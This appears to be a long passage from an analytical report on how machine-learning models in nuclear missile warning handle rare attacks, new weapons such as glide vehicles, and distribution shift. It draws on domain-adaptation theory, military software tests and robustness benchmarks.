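Nobody can calculate the floor for a nuclear attack, because that would require knowing how often an attack produces each sensor picture. Nielsen adds that the sum is often intractable even when the probabilities are known. The formula is mainly useful for showing whether a change could lower the floor.

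### How likely an attack was to begin with

So far we have assumed the two events are equally likely, but nuclear attacks are extremely rare. That makes the overall error rate a poor guide. If the chance of an attack on any night is one in a million, a model that never reports one is wrong only one night in a million.

The two error rates are more informative, and Nielsen's identity limits them however likely an attack is. The probability of a false alarm in a harmless event plus the probability of missing a real attack must be at least 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance. If TV is 0.6, the two add up to at least 40 per cent, so a crew that insisted on a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would miss at least 39 per cent of attacks.

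Where to strike that balance depends on the prior odds and on how bad each mistake would be. The rule with the lowest expected cost is to report an attack when

P(data | attack) / P(data | no attack) > [P(no attack) × cost of a false alarm] / [P(attack) × cost of a missed attack]

A model can estimate the left-hand side from data and physics. The costs on the right are political judgements, and the probability of an attack is hardly better grounded. In a lecture for physicists on classifying events, Cowan (2026) gives an example in which one event in a thousand is the kind being sought. An experimenter can often support such a figure by counting past events, but there have been no large nuclear missile attacks to count.

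Two well-informed analysts could therefore disagree widely, even when the evidence is very strong. Suppose one puts the chance of an attack tonight at one in 1,000 and the other at one in 100,000, and the sensor data is 10,000 times as likely if there is an attack as if there is not. After seeing the data, the first analyst should put the probability of an attack at about 91 per cent and the second at about 9 per cent.

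A more capable model could still do better than a narrow one trained in peacetime. It could detect from news reports that a crisis had begun. Multiplying the model's odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old would then correct them without retraining. But someone has to judge how large the correction should be, or a model has to imitate such judgements.

The model and the president can also both count the same crisis. If the model raises the odds of an attack a hundredfold because of the news, and a president who has read the same news raises them a hundredfold again, the crisis has multiplied the odds by 10,000. A model that reported only the likelihood ratio from the sensor data would avoid this, but frightened people would then have to estimate the prior odds of an attack, which are the hardest number to estimate.

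### When the learned relation fails

A model can have good data and sensible expectations and still misread a new weapon. The best-known guarantee against this comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

target error ≤ source error + ½*d* + λ

The source is the training data, and the target is the data the model receives in use. The source error is the model's error on data like its training data. The divergence *d* runs from 0 to 2 and measures how well models of the same kind can distinguish source inputs from target inputs. Developers can estimate it without correct answers by training a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, *d* is close to 0. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single model of that kind can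 achieve on the source and target data.

Suppose a new batch of satellites produces slightly different images. With a source error of 1 per cent, a divergence *d* of 0.1 and a λ of 2 per cent, the target error is at most 8 per cent, which is a useful guarantee. But a classifier could almost always tell a glider's mid-flight track from a ballistic one. In that case *d* is close to 2, half of it is close to 1, and the bound allows an error of 100 per cent.

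A bound of 100 per cent is only an upper limit on the model's error rate. The model might do far better, which is why experiments on real models matter. But the bound gives a commander no mathematical reason to trust the model on a truly new weapon.

Nobody can measure the λ term without labelled examples of the new weapon, and it may be large. An orbital weapon and a satellite launch can give a model the same input if it is given only a rocket's final speed. The correct answers differ, so no such model can do well on both.

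Greater capability can strengthen or weaken this guarantee. A more flexible family of models is more likely to contain one that handles both old and new weapons, which lowers λ. But *d* is a maximum over the same family, so adding models can only raise *d* or leave it unchanged, and the guarantee can weaken even as the model's real performance improves.

Collecting more of the usual data does little to prepare a model for a new weapon. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) presents a related error bound with separate terms for the best achievable error, limited training data, concept shift and covariate shift. Another thousand recordings of ordinary missile tests would reduce only the term for limited data.

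Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that no learning method can escape these limits in general without labelled examples from the new setting or further assumptions. One of their examples can be adapted to missile warning. Suppose every event in training is harmless and produces an odd-numbered reading, and every event in the war is an attack and produces an even-numbered one. The relation between reading and event never changes, so this is pure covariate shift. The odd and even readings cover the same range, so the measured divergence is almost zero for a model that classifies by a cutoff. The model learns to classify everything as harmless and misses nearly every attack.

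The example is neater than real sensor data would ever be, but it shows that a shift can look tiny by a standard measure and still be disastrous if nothing in the training data reveals the difference.

A popular remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new data. Ben-David, Luu and their co-authors show that this can greatly help on one task and greatly harm on another, even though the two tasks have identical training data. Reweighting also cannot create missing examples, such as gliding tracks when the training data has none. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) point out that the guarantees for reweighting typically become vacuous when the training data does not cover the new cases.

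Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that recordings from the new setting help even without labels, but that the number of examples required can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. Satellite recordings of Russian and Chinese glider tests could provide such examples, but there would be no earlier recordings of a weapon that first flew in the attack itself.

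### Recognising that an input is new

A model that can't classify a new weapon might at least flag it as unfamiliar and leave the decision to the crew. This task, called out-of-distribution detection, is hard to learn because the detector has to separate familiar inputs from new ones without having seen any new ones in training.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024, extending their 2022 conference paper) analyzes when a model can learn to tell new kinds of input from familiar ones. Detection counts as learnable if a single method, given enough examples of familiar inputs, can get arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error in every situation considered. No method can do this if those situations include ones where familiar and new inputs overlap. Detection can also be unlearnable when they never overlap, because finite training data doesn't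 show exactly where the familiar region ends.

One theorem by Fang and his co-authors does support using larger models. It covers cases with a single familiar class and a finite number of possible inputs, where enough training would eventually include every familiar input. Detection is then learnable only if the model can represent almost every way of dividing inputs into familiar and new, which requires a large capacity. Even so, they conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

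*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that a lack of overlap between familiar and new inputs does not guarantee that a model can learn to detect the new ones, even if its capacity is unlimited. Detection becomes learnable if a known minimum distance separates new inputs from familiar ones, because a detector can then flag everything further than that distance from all its training examples. It is also learnable if there is no overlap and the probability of either the familiar or the new inputs varies smoothly. The amount of training data needed may be impossible to state in advance, unless the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size.

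By this standard, a glider in mid-flight is a good candidate for detection because its track lies far from any ballistic one, but a coasting orbital weapon is a bad candidate because its track overlaps with those of real satellites.

The distance between new and old data also depends on what the model computes from its inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri note that the two may separate inside a suitably trained neural network even if the raw inputs do not. A more capable model may therefore detect novelty better by computing more revealing quantities, such as whether an object is losing energy. But a network trained only to separate missiles from clouds could discard the features that make a glider unusual.

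A flag has limited value in any case, because it shows the crew only that an input is strange, not whether it is dangerous. In a war with heavy jamming, almost every track might be strange, and a detector that flagged them all would be useless.

Some methods test for a change across many inputs instead of judging each one. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a monitor that raises an alarm only when a shift has increased a model's error. The monitor needs the correct answers, though they can arrive late. In a nuclear attack, they would not be available until the first detonation.

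In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) diagnose shifts without needing the true answers. They tested paired monitors on a simulated aircraft taxiing by camera, one to detect a degraded camera and the other an unfamiliar airport. The alerts took about 15 and 22 iterations on average, against 38 and 63 for an older method. A large missile attack might supply that many tracks within minutes, but a small first wave would not. The diagnosis also relies on a degraded camera changing only the images, not the aircraft's actual position. An attacker who hits a radar just before launching would break the equivalent assumption for missile warning, because the sensor and the events it observes would change together.

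### Shifts chosen by an opponent

Natural shifts, such as the moonrise that caused a false alarm at the Thule radar, hit a model's weak point only by chance, so average accuracy over many of them is a fair guide to accuracy on the next one. An opponent who has studied the system will look for the weak point, so the relevant measure is accuracy under the worst shift that opponent can find and has the means to create.

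This raises the floor itself. If an opponent can make an attack and a harmless event look the same, any model can classify at most one of them correctly, as *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) puts it. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, turn this idea into a formula for two equally likely events:

minimum error = ½(1 − D_ε)

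Here ε is the furthest the opponent can move any one sensor reading. D_ε is the smallest possible share of pairs more than 2ε apart when each attack reading is paired with a harmless one. When ε is zero, D_ε equals TV and the formula is the same as the earlier one.

If decoys read 0 on some scale and warheads read 10, a perfect model makes no mistakes. An opponent who can move each reading by up to 4 gains nothing, because warheads still read at least 6 and decoys at most 4. An opponent who can move them by 5 can make both read 5, which raises the lowest possible error rate from zero to 50 per cent. A model might therefore make no mistakes as an opponent's disguises improve, then become useless after one further improvement.

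The formula assumes that the opponent can alter both kinds of event. An attacker can alter warheads and decoys but can't control sunlight on clouds, so the formula overstates the danger of confusing a missile with natural clutter. It also assumes that the opponent knows the model's weaknesses exactly. Russia could adjust the Iskander after each attack on Ukraine, but a country planning a nuclear attack can't rehearse it against the real warning system. It could still rehearse against a copy, and if developers built the warning model on an openly available general-purpose one, part of that copy would be free to download.

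Comparing sensors is a partial defence. In *Feature Shift Detection*, Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021) consider an opponent who has captured one sensor in a military network and replays its readings from an earlier day. Each reading looks normal by itself, but the replay doesn't match the current readings from neighbouring sensors. Their method checks whether each sensor's readings still fit the rest, so it can also identify the captured sensor. It assumes that the opponent can't see or control the other sensors. If the opponent controls them all, Kulinski et al. see no hope of detecting the attack from sensor data alone. Destroying the other sensors would have much the same effect, since there would be nothing left to compare.

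### What physical law adds

The impossibility theorems allow for almost any relation between data and events, including absurd ones like the odd and even readings, but physics constrains how missiles behave. Gravity and drag follow the same laws for a weapon nobody has seen before as for a familiar one, so a model that has learned those laws has a basis for extrapolating.

A glider that slows from 6 to 3 kilometres per second at a nearly constant height loses ½(6,000² − 3,000²) joules per kilogram, or 13.5 million, about three times the energy in a kilogram of TNT. Most of that has to end up as heat. A model that had learned this physics could infer that the object was in the atmosphere and very hot, and that an infrared satellite overhead should be able to detect it. A false radar track would fail that check. This inference requires no gliders in the training data and applies to any glider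 an opponent could design.

This is consistent with the theorems. They require a further assumption, and physical law serves as one because it rules out most of the worst cases.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives the argument some theoretical support. A causal model represents which things cause which, so it can predict what happens when one cause changes and the rest stay the same. Richens and Everitt prove that any system able to perform well under a large enough set of shifts must have learned at least an approximate causal model. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to perform nearly as well as possible, and the shortfall grows in proportion to the model's errors while these are small. The shifts they consider include the removal of some inputs, as happens when a radar is lost.

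The proof covers changes to causes already in the model, but not new causes. Whether it applies to a glider therefore depends on how the model represents flight. If the model includes lift as a variable, set to zero for ordinary warheads, a glider is a change in that variable's value. A model that includes only gravity and drag has no variable for lift and may treat the glider's track as sensor error. A warning system would also have to identify which shift had occurred, a step that Richens and Everitt's idealised case omits.

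Learning the right physics from the tracks alone is harder. A rule that objects follow ballistic arcs fits every past ballistic flight as well as the full laws of motion do, so the training data gives no reason to prefer the laws. Richens and Everitt note more generally that data from one setting usually does not settle which causal model is correct. Engineers can get around this by writing the equations of motion into the tracker. A general-purpose model may have learned those equations from textbooks, but it might still fail to apply them to forty seconds of noisy data.

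Estimates based on correct physical laws can still be far off in the details. In the dispute over a glider's brightness, for example, they differed by a factor of seventeen. The laws are most reliable for motion and energy, and a model can't use them to infer why an enemy struck a radar.

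## Tests of machine learning on missile tracks and military targets

In theory, a model faced with a new weapon could perform almost as well as usual or fail completely. Tests of military software narrow that range a little. The test closest to missile warning involved False Track Reduction, Northrop Grumman's software for the US Space Force, which sorts tracks by features such as speed, shape and altitude.

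### False Track Reduction

The software is meant to relieve crews of false alarms. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. That works out to five or six real events a month and more than 200 false alarms a day. The Space Force expects new satellites to increase the number of potential events.

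The software measures dozens of features of each track and uses patterns from operational logs to classify the track as real or false. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, it could remove 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding any real events. Based on the monthly figures, that would still leave the crew with about 43 false tracks a day to sort through, or 240 for every real event.

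Public accounts differ on what happens to a rejected track. According to Sodders, the aim is to show operators fewer false events. But John Stengel, the Northrop director responsible for the software, told C4ISRNET that it would show doubtful tracks to the operator and let the operator decide. If the software hides the track of an unfamiliar weapon, the crew will miss it. If it only labels the track as doubtful, an analyst can still correct the mistake, but may not examine the track closely after watching the software correctly reject thousands of clouds.

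### What "no real event discarded" shows

A perfect score on a small number of real tracks is weak evidence. Suppose the software discards a real track with probability *p*, and the test contains *n* independent real tracks. The chance of a perfect score is

P(no real track discarded) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The usual 95 per cent upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For large *n*, this limit is close to 3/*n*.

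Sodders does not say how many of the 100,000 tracks were real. If the study used the operational ratio of 1,200 to 1, about 83 were, and the upper limit on the share of real missiles the software would discard is 3/83, or about 3.6 per cent. Software that discarded one real missile in 28 would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of discarding none in this test.

The ratio is uncertain too. An Air & Space Forces Magazine article from when the Space-Based Infrared System was coming into service reported more than 300 missile events in a typical year, while the newer figures imply only about 65. The two counts may use different definitions of an event, and one launch can produce several tracks. If 300 a year were right, a sample of 100,000 tracks would include about 385 real ones, and the limit would fall to 0.8 per cent. The developers may also have added real tracks from archives, which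 would lower the limit further.

How the developers ran the test matters as much as the count. Forty launches of the same missile from the same range are less informative than forty different launches. If the developers trained and tested the model on the same tracks, the calculation doesn't apply. They may also have set the rejection threshold just low enough to keep every real track in the set, which would guarantee a perfect score. If the set had 83 real tracks, the next real track of the same kind would then have about a one-in-84 chance of falling below the threshold.

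These limits don't apply to a weapon that was absent from the set, because the set has no tracks of it. If the set includes one flight of the weapon and the software correctly keeps it, the upper limit on the miss rate for that weapon is still 95 per cent. Ten flights without a miss lower the limit to 26 per cent, and lowering it below 1 per cent takes about 300. Few types of long-range missile ever fly that many times. Simulation can provide the missing flights, but it tests the software only on the simulator's version of the weapon.

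The software would probably keep the boost track of a glide vehicle or an orbital weapon, so the danger of a wrong rejection comes mostly later in the flight. Developers could reduce that danger by having the software reject only tracks that closely match known clutter, which would let many unfamiliar weapons through by default. They have a far better sample of clutter than of missiles, since the set contained more than 99,000 false tracks, again assuming the operational ratio. Software that kept only close matches to known missiles would reject the unfamiliar weapons, and Stengel describes the use of "profiles" of proven characteristics, which sounds closer to this riskier design. In war, however, the safer design would also let through burning fuel depots, dazzled images and nuclear explosions, and the crew would have to sort them.

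Stengel said that when countries modify their weapons or build new ones, "we then have to take those and add them to the training scenarios". Adding them is possible only for weapons the United States has already observed.

### Whether the software is in service

The Space Force planned to accept False Track Reduction for operational use by March 2025. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, also reported that the satellites' ground stations would start using it operationally that year. Neither the Space Force nor Northrop appears to have announced that this happened. In April 2025, Space Systems Command, the Space Force's acquisition arm, announced the acceptance of new mobile ground stations for the same satellites, but that is a separate project.

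Missile warning seems to use machine learning of some kind. On 23 September 2025, the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted new data-processing software for FORGE, the ground system that is replacing older equipment for the warning satellites. SciTec (2025), which developed the software, says it includes "AI/ML throughout the stack" and that this makes the system more sensitive and helps it detect "more and stealthier threats sooner". SciTec gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or result on unfamiliar weapons. The announcements by Space Systems Command and Space Operations Command, whose crews use the system, mention greater accuracy but not machine learning.

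The public evidence for machine learning in FORGE is therefore one sentence from the contractor, which does not specify what the models do. Removing noise from an image is a very different task from deciding whether a track is a missile. Even so, the sentence goes further than the conclusion of the Washington workshop in February 2025, where specialists thought the United States was probably still exploring machine learning in early warning.

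FORGE could also cause distribution shift for any other model that uses its output. Stengel told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, and more sensitive processing may do the same. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, warns that even an update to sensor software can shift the data. So a false-track filter trained on logs from before September 2025 might receive different inputs after that date, even without enemy action.

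*Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force has retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites as it prepares to field a new warning architecture. Space Operations Command expects FORGE to handle data from the current satellites and from new ones in geostationary, polar, medium and low orbits. In peacetime, developers can run old and new equipment side by side, label the new tracks and retrain their models, but they could not do this if half the satellites were lost overnight.

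### A confident target recogniser

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a test in which a military model failed after its data changed, as described by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. The experimental program performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Its accuracy dropped to about 25 per cent when the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly above.

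The program's confidence stayed at about 90 per cent, which worried Simpson more than the errors. That figure implies odds of nine to one that an answer is right, but the true odds were one to three. Anyone who trusted it would have overstated the odds 27-fold. If fusion software gives more weight to the more confident sensor, a failing model that still reports 90 per cent can also outweigh a working one that accurately reports 70 per cent.

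The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once in this test, so it is unclear which change hurt the model's performance. Simpson did not give a sample size or describe the model. The test is also several years old, and a newer model might do better. But the changes were modest by the standards of a nuclear war, since the targets were still missiles and both sensors were working.

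Simpson blamed the training data, and the obvious remedy is to make it more varied. Developers of driverless cars can collect pictures of pedestrians from every angle, but armed forces have far fewer pictures of Chinese and Russian missiles, often from only one angle, so they use synthetic images.

Another remedy is for the model to lower its confidence on unfamiliar data. The National Academies concluded in 2023 that AI models "cannot robustly detect" such data, and that slight sensor noise, perhaps invisible to a person, can cause them to make errors. They recommend testing models on data kept out of training and monitoring their performance in operation. The value of such a test depends heavily on which data are kept out, since the Air Force's program would have passed if tested only on more pictures of single missiles taken at an oblique angle.

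Radar research offers a more hopeful approach to changes in the background. Radar echoes from waves, called sea clutter, can hide a faint target. *Meta learning for adaptive sea clutter suppression* notes that learned methods for removing this clutter often fail when the sea state differs from the training data. It proposes a model that can adapt to a new sea state from a handful of samples.

A similar method might help a warning radar cope with jamming or with air disturbed by a nuclear explosion. The radar could record the new noise from a patch of sky known to be empty and adjust to it before the next missile appeared. But it could not collect samples of a new missile until that missile was in flight. An opponent could also change the jamming once the model had adapted.

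Some designers leave unfamiliar cases to people. *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* describes an aid for analysts of infrared satellite data. The aid combines a classifier, a filter for false data, and a tool that compares each track with historical ones. Its premise is that algorithms handle large volumes of data well, while trained operators are better at recognising unusual situations. The historical comparison would find no good match for a new weapon. Seeing this would give an analyst a useful warning that a single threat score would hide.

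### Predicting and classifying glide vehicles

Researchers outside government have few recordings of glide vehicles, so they simulate the flights and train models to predict where the vehicle will go next. Most of these studies report high accuracy, but the results depend heavily on how much the test flights differed from the training flights.

*Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (Baradaran, 2025) provides a weak test. Baradaran appears to have simulated a single 300-second flight, trained three networks on 80 per cent of the data and tested them on the rest. The simulation uses fixed lift and drag coefficients and has no equation for turning left or right, so the test contains no sideways manoeuvre. The average error is 3,110, presumably in metres. If the data points are a tenth of a second apart, as in the simulation, the vehicle moves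 only about 500 metres between them, and repeating the last known position would have predicted the next one more accurately than the networks did.

A stronger test uses vehicle types that are absent from the training data. In *Intelligent Trajectory Prediction Algorithm for Hypersonic Vehicle Based on Sparse Associative Structure*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) generated 15,000 different flights for training and validation, then tested their model on 250 flights by each of three other vehicle types with different masses and cross-sections. The model predicts the vehicle's lift, drag and bank angle (how far it rolls to turn) and feeds them into the equations of motion. They report that its prediction error was about half that of a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard model for sequences.

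The study by Liu and colleagues is useful evidence that a model can cope with an unfamiliar vehicle, but the same simulator produced all the flights. The new vehicles had different dimensions but obeyed the same equations and turned in the same basic patterns, so their behaviour was familiar. The study also compares models with one another only on the new vehicles, so it doesn't show how much accuracy each model lost in moving from old vehicles to new ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that complex manoeuvres and long-term predictions remain difficult.

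*Enhanced Trajectory Forecasting for Hypersonic Glide Vehicle via Physics-Embedded Neural ODE (2024)* tested how much building physical laws into a model improves its predictions. The researchers, based in China, simulated 1,440 flights in which a glide vehicle skipped through the atmosphere while turning in a C or S shape. Their model, PhysNODE, uses a neural network to estimate the unknown forces on the vehicle and the equations of motion to calculate its path. They compared it with several other models, including a Transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots. Each model received 100 seconds of flight and predicted the next 100. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and true positions.

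| Training flights | PhysNODE | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.6 km | 33.5 km |
| 600 | 3.0 km | 24.3 km |
| 1,200 | 1.9 km | 17.5 km |

With 100 training flights, PhysNODE was about three times as accurate as the Transformer with 1,200. This fits the theoretical argument that physical laws can stand in for missing data. However, the Transformer trained on 1,200 flights predicted altitude better than PhysNODE did. Both were small networks trained from scratch on simulated tracks, so the Transformer's result is weak evidence of how a large general-purpose model would perform.

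Adding the vehicle's intended target to PhysNODE's inputs reduced the error only from 5.55 to 5.44 kilometres with 100 training flights. Over 100 seconds, the forces on the vehicle seem to matter much more than its target. The target might matter more over the ten minutes or longer that an intercontinental warning system would need to predict.

The researchers chose the training and test flights at random from the same collection, so the models had trained on both C-shaped and S-shaped turns. A harder test would be to train a model only on C turns and test it on S turns. The first half of an S looks like a C, so the model would probably predict that the vehicle would keep turning the same way.

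*MSCNN-BiLSTM-AM (2025)*, another study of hypersonic trajectories, also tests only mild sensor loss. Its model still performs well under "extreme conditions" of 7 per cent outliers and 8 per cent missing data. If the gaps fall at random, a model can fill many of them from neighbouring points, but the loss of a radar could remove most of a track at once.

Chen reports in *Chinese researchers say they have developed AI to predict course* that scientists at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have a method that could start a response to a glide weapon with three minutes' lead time. A radar at the target would first detect a fast glider only a little over two minutes before impact. To get three minutes, the system would probably need tracks from a satellite or a radar further forward, and both might be lost in a war.

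Other models are designed to identify the vehicle or its target. *A Machine Learning Approach to Classify Hypersonic Vehicle Trajectories (2021)* reports high accuracy in using short segments of flight to distinguish between different glide vehicles and a ballistic re-entry vehicle. Accuracy rises with time after launch, but later warnings are less useful. Kwon (2025) presents a method for inferring a glider's target and reports that it was faster and more accurate than existing methods in simulation.

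Sorting vehicles into known types is easier than recognising that a vehicle belongs to none of them. *Machine Learning for Speech Forensics and Hypersonic Vehicle Applications*, a Purdue University thesis, covers both glide vehicles and computer-generated speech. Its speech model separated known speech synthesisers from ones absent from its training data. The equivalent test for missile warning would leave one glide vehicle out of training and check whether the model could still separate its tracks from those of known vehicles. The speech result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that a missile classifier could do the same, especially against an orbital weapon that moves like a satellite.

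### Keeping threat models current

If a machine-learning model depends on examples of each weapon, its performance in a crisis depends partly on how quickly its developers can add new examples. *Simulating the Skies* (Grimes, Green and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process for simulating a threat. Intelligence agencies supply the known characteristics, engineers build a simulation and calibrate it against flight-test data, and government and contractor teams review it until they accredit it for use. The review often takes months, while an opponent can alter a drone in weeks.

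Grimes and colleagues work for a defence contractor that develops such simulations, so they have an interest in presenting the current process as too slow. Their comparison also fits drones better than intercontinental missiles, which take years to develop and usually fly in tests that other countries can observe. But an opponent can change a missile's flight path, decoys or software much faster than its airframe, as Russia has reportedly done with the Iskander.

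A faster review would still lack data, because infrared satellites may capture only a brief heat signature of a new weapon and miss the rest of its behaviour, as Grimes and colleagues point out. They propose using AI to infer the missing characteristics and generate synthetic examples. This could give developers a useful range of possibilities, but a training set built from one wrong guess would make the model confidently wrong. If a glider's brightness is in dispute, for example, a developer could train on the whole published range instead of one estimate.

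Old categories can also mislead a model that has plenty of data. Dunham (2020) surveyed Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean missiles and found that most could manoeuvre in ways that set them apart from ballistic missiles, but American guidance called many of them ballistic. Dunham proposes treating manoeuvrability as a spectrum. A model trained on the old labels may classify such a missile as "ballistic", which is correct according to those labels, and then pass it to software that predicts its impact point by assuming a ballistic path.

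Developers also have to retest each retrained model on familiar cases before they deliver it. FORGE may speed up delivery. SciTec says it can now send improvements to the operational system continuously, and Space Operations Command describes rapid updates. Neither says how long it takes to go from the first recording of a new weapon to a tested model that can recognise it.

*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports on a September 2026 request from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the armed forces. According to the request, existing tools struggle to "track emerging threats, and keep threat models current" and to separate objects that are close together. The unit wants software that combines radar, satellite images, video and classified intelligence reports.

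The software must display results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. It must handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to five gigabytes, or about three hours of normal traffic. These requirements would help in a large attack, when data would arrive in a rush. But they cover only how fast the software processes data, not how fast developers can update its threat models, so software with a year-old threat model could still meet the two-second target.

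The Defense Innovation Unit also wants alerts with confidence scores, which could go to an analyst or directly into an automated process. The Air Force test showed how misleading such scores can be. Contractors are supposed to demonstrate large gains in speed and accuracy over existing systems, but they could do that using only familiar missiles. To find out how a tool handles an emerging threat, the Pentagon could withhold every track and report of one missile type during development, then test the tool on that missile.

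## Experiments on whether larger and more broadly trained models cope better with shift

If the Pentagon tested a missile-warning tool by withholding one missile type from its training data, it would probably keep the results secret. Civilian researchers publish similar tests, in which they train several models, change the data in one respect and compare how much accuracy each model loses. Their data are photographs, satellite images, traffic readings and tables, so the size of a loss is a poor guide to missile warning. Findings about whether larger or more broadly trained models lose less accuracy, and on which kinds of shift, may carry over better.

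### Shifted accuracy and ordinary accuracy

By about 2021, researchers had found that a model's accuracy on shifted images usually rises with its accuracy on ordinary ones. A better model therefore tends to do better after a shift even if it has no special ability to handle one. Taori and colleagues had proposed a measure in 2020 that separates the two effects:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − the shifted accuracy that ordinary accuracy predicts

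Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on shifted images minus the accuracy predicted from its score on ordinary images. The prediction normally comes from a line fitted to many standard models, but a small example can illustrate the calculation. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) reports results for three networks trained on one collection of aerial scenes and tested on another. The smallest, ResNet-18, scored 97.47 per cent on ordinary images and 88.21 per cent on shifted ones. The middle one, ResNet-50, scored 97.68 and 90.98 per cent, a gain of 0.21 points on ordinary images and 2.77 points on shifted ones. The largest, ViT-B/16, gained another 0.21 points on ordinary images, so a line through the first two networks predicts that it will score 93.75 per cent on shifted images. It scored 93.34 per cent,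 which gives an effective robustness of −0.41 points, or roughly zero.

Two networks are too few for a reliable baseline, and a handful of images could account for a difference of 0.21 points. But the example shows why effective robustness can mislead a buyer. ViT-B/16 made over 40 per cent fewer errors on the shifted images than ResNet-18, so someone who had to rely on one of them would want the larger model whatever its score on that measure.

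CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, seemed to break the pattern. It learned from hundreds of millions of web images and their captions, and did much better on the classic shifted test sets than models trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. In 2022 Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of CLIP's training images was the main cause. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) supports this with controlled training experiments. CLIP models coped better with an unfamiliar style of picture when their training covered more of the other styles. Clip art and paintings helped a lot with sketches, while infographics and quick doodles helped little or did slight harm. Even with varied training, the models did worse than one trained on images similar to the test images.

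Captions in the training data may matter as well as its variety. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared image classifiers and found that models trained on images and text together took 14 of the top 15 places for accuracy on shifted images. The best of them scored 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the best self-supervised model trained on a large collection of images alone.

### Noisy and degraded inputs

Jamming, dazzling and the disturbed air after a nuclear explosion degrade the signal from a missile without changing what the missile is. The most similar experiments corrupt test images but keep their correct labels the same.

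*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 133 forms of damage to the pictures in multiple-choice questions and tested 11 models that accept images and text. The table shows the percentage of professional-level questions that three sizes of one model, Qwen3-VL, answered correctly. Size is in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The averages for damaged pictures are derived from the study's summary figures.

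| Picture | 4 billion | 8 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 31.5 | 35.2 | 40.7 |
| Damaged, average | 32.0 | 34.7 | 38.6 |
| Damaged, worst case | 24.1 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Removed | 24.4 | 23.8 | 23.7 |

With intact pictures, the largest version leads the smallest by about 9 points. Damage to the pictures cuts that lead to under 7 points on average and to 2 in the worst case. The largest version therefore loses more, but it stays level or ahead as long as there is still a picture to work from. The test had only 532 questions, so gaps of a point or two may be due to chance. The largest version also uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. On an easier set of questions, size made no consistent difference. Saxena and colleagues conclude that robustness does not follow parameter count.

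How bad a picture looked to a person was also a poor predictor of how much scores fell. Severe darkening lowered the score on the easier set by 1.6 points, while a mild frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 graded types of damage at full strength. Sensitivity to geometry would be a drawback for a model that uses images from low-orbit satellites, whose viewing angle keeps changing.

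*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) laid text over the pictures and found a clearer disadvantage to size in the same family of models. The 2-billion-parameter version changed its answer on 25 per cent of questions and the three larger versions on 38 to 49 per cent, although accuracy on clean pictures generally rose with size. On another set of questions, larger models changed more right answers to wrong ones and also more wrong answers to right ones.

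Satellite images resemble warning data more than exam questions do. In *REOBench*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested two sizes of RemoteCLIP, a version of CLIP for aerial and satellite images, on images damaged in 12 ways, including haze, blur and noise. Scores are out of 100 on each task's usual measure.

| Task | Smaller, clean | Smaller, damaged | Larger, clean | Larger, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
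| Classify a whole scene | 96.9 | 89.0 | 95.5 | 90.3 |
| Label every pixel | 50.3 | 45.1 | 56.7 | 50.3 |
| Find objects | 60.4 | 54.9 | 70.2 | 64.0 |

On whole scenes, the larger model scored slightly lower than the smaller one before the shift and higher after it, which is a gain in robustness. On the other two tasks, its score fell slightly more than the smaller model's but was still much higher after the shift. Of the three tasks, finding objects is probably the closest to spotting a missile plume.

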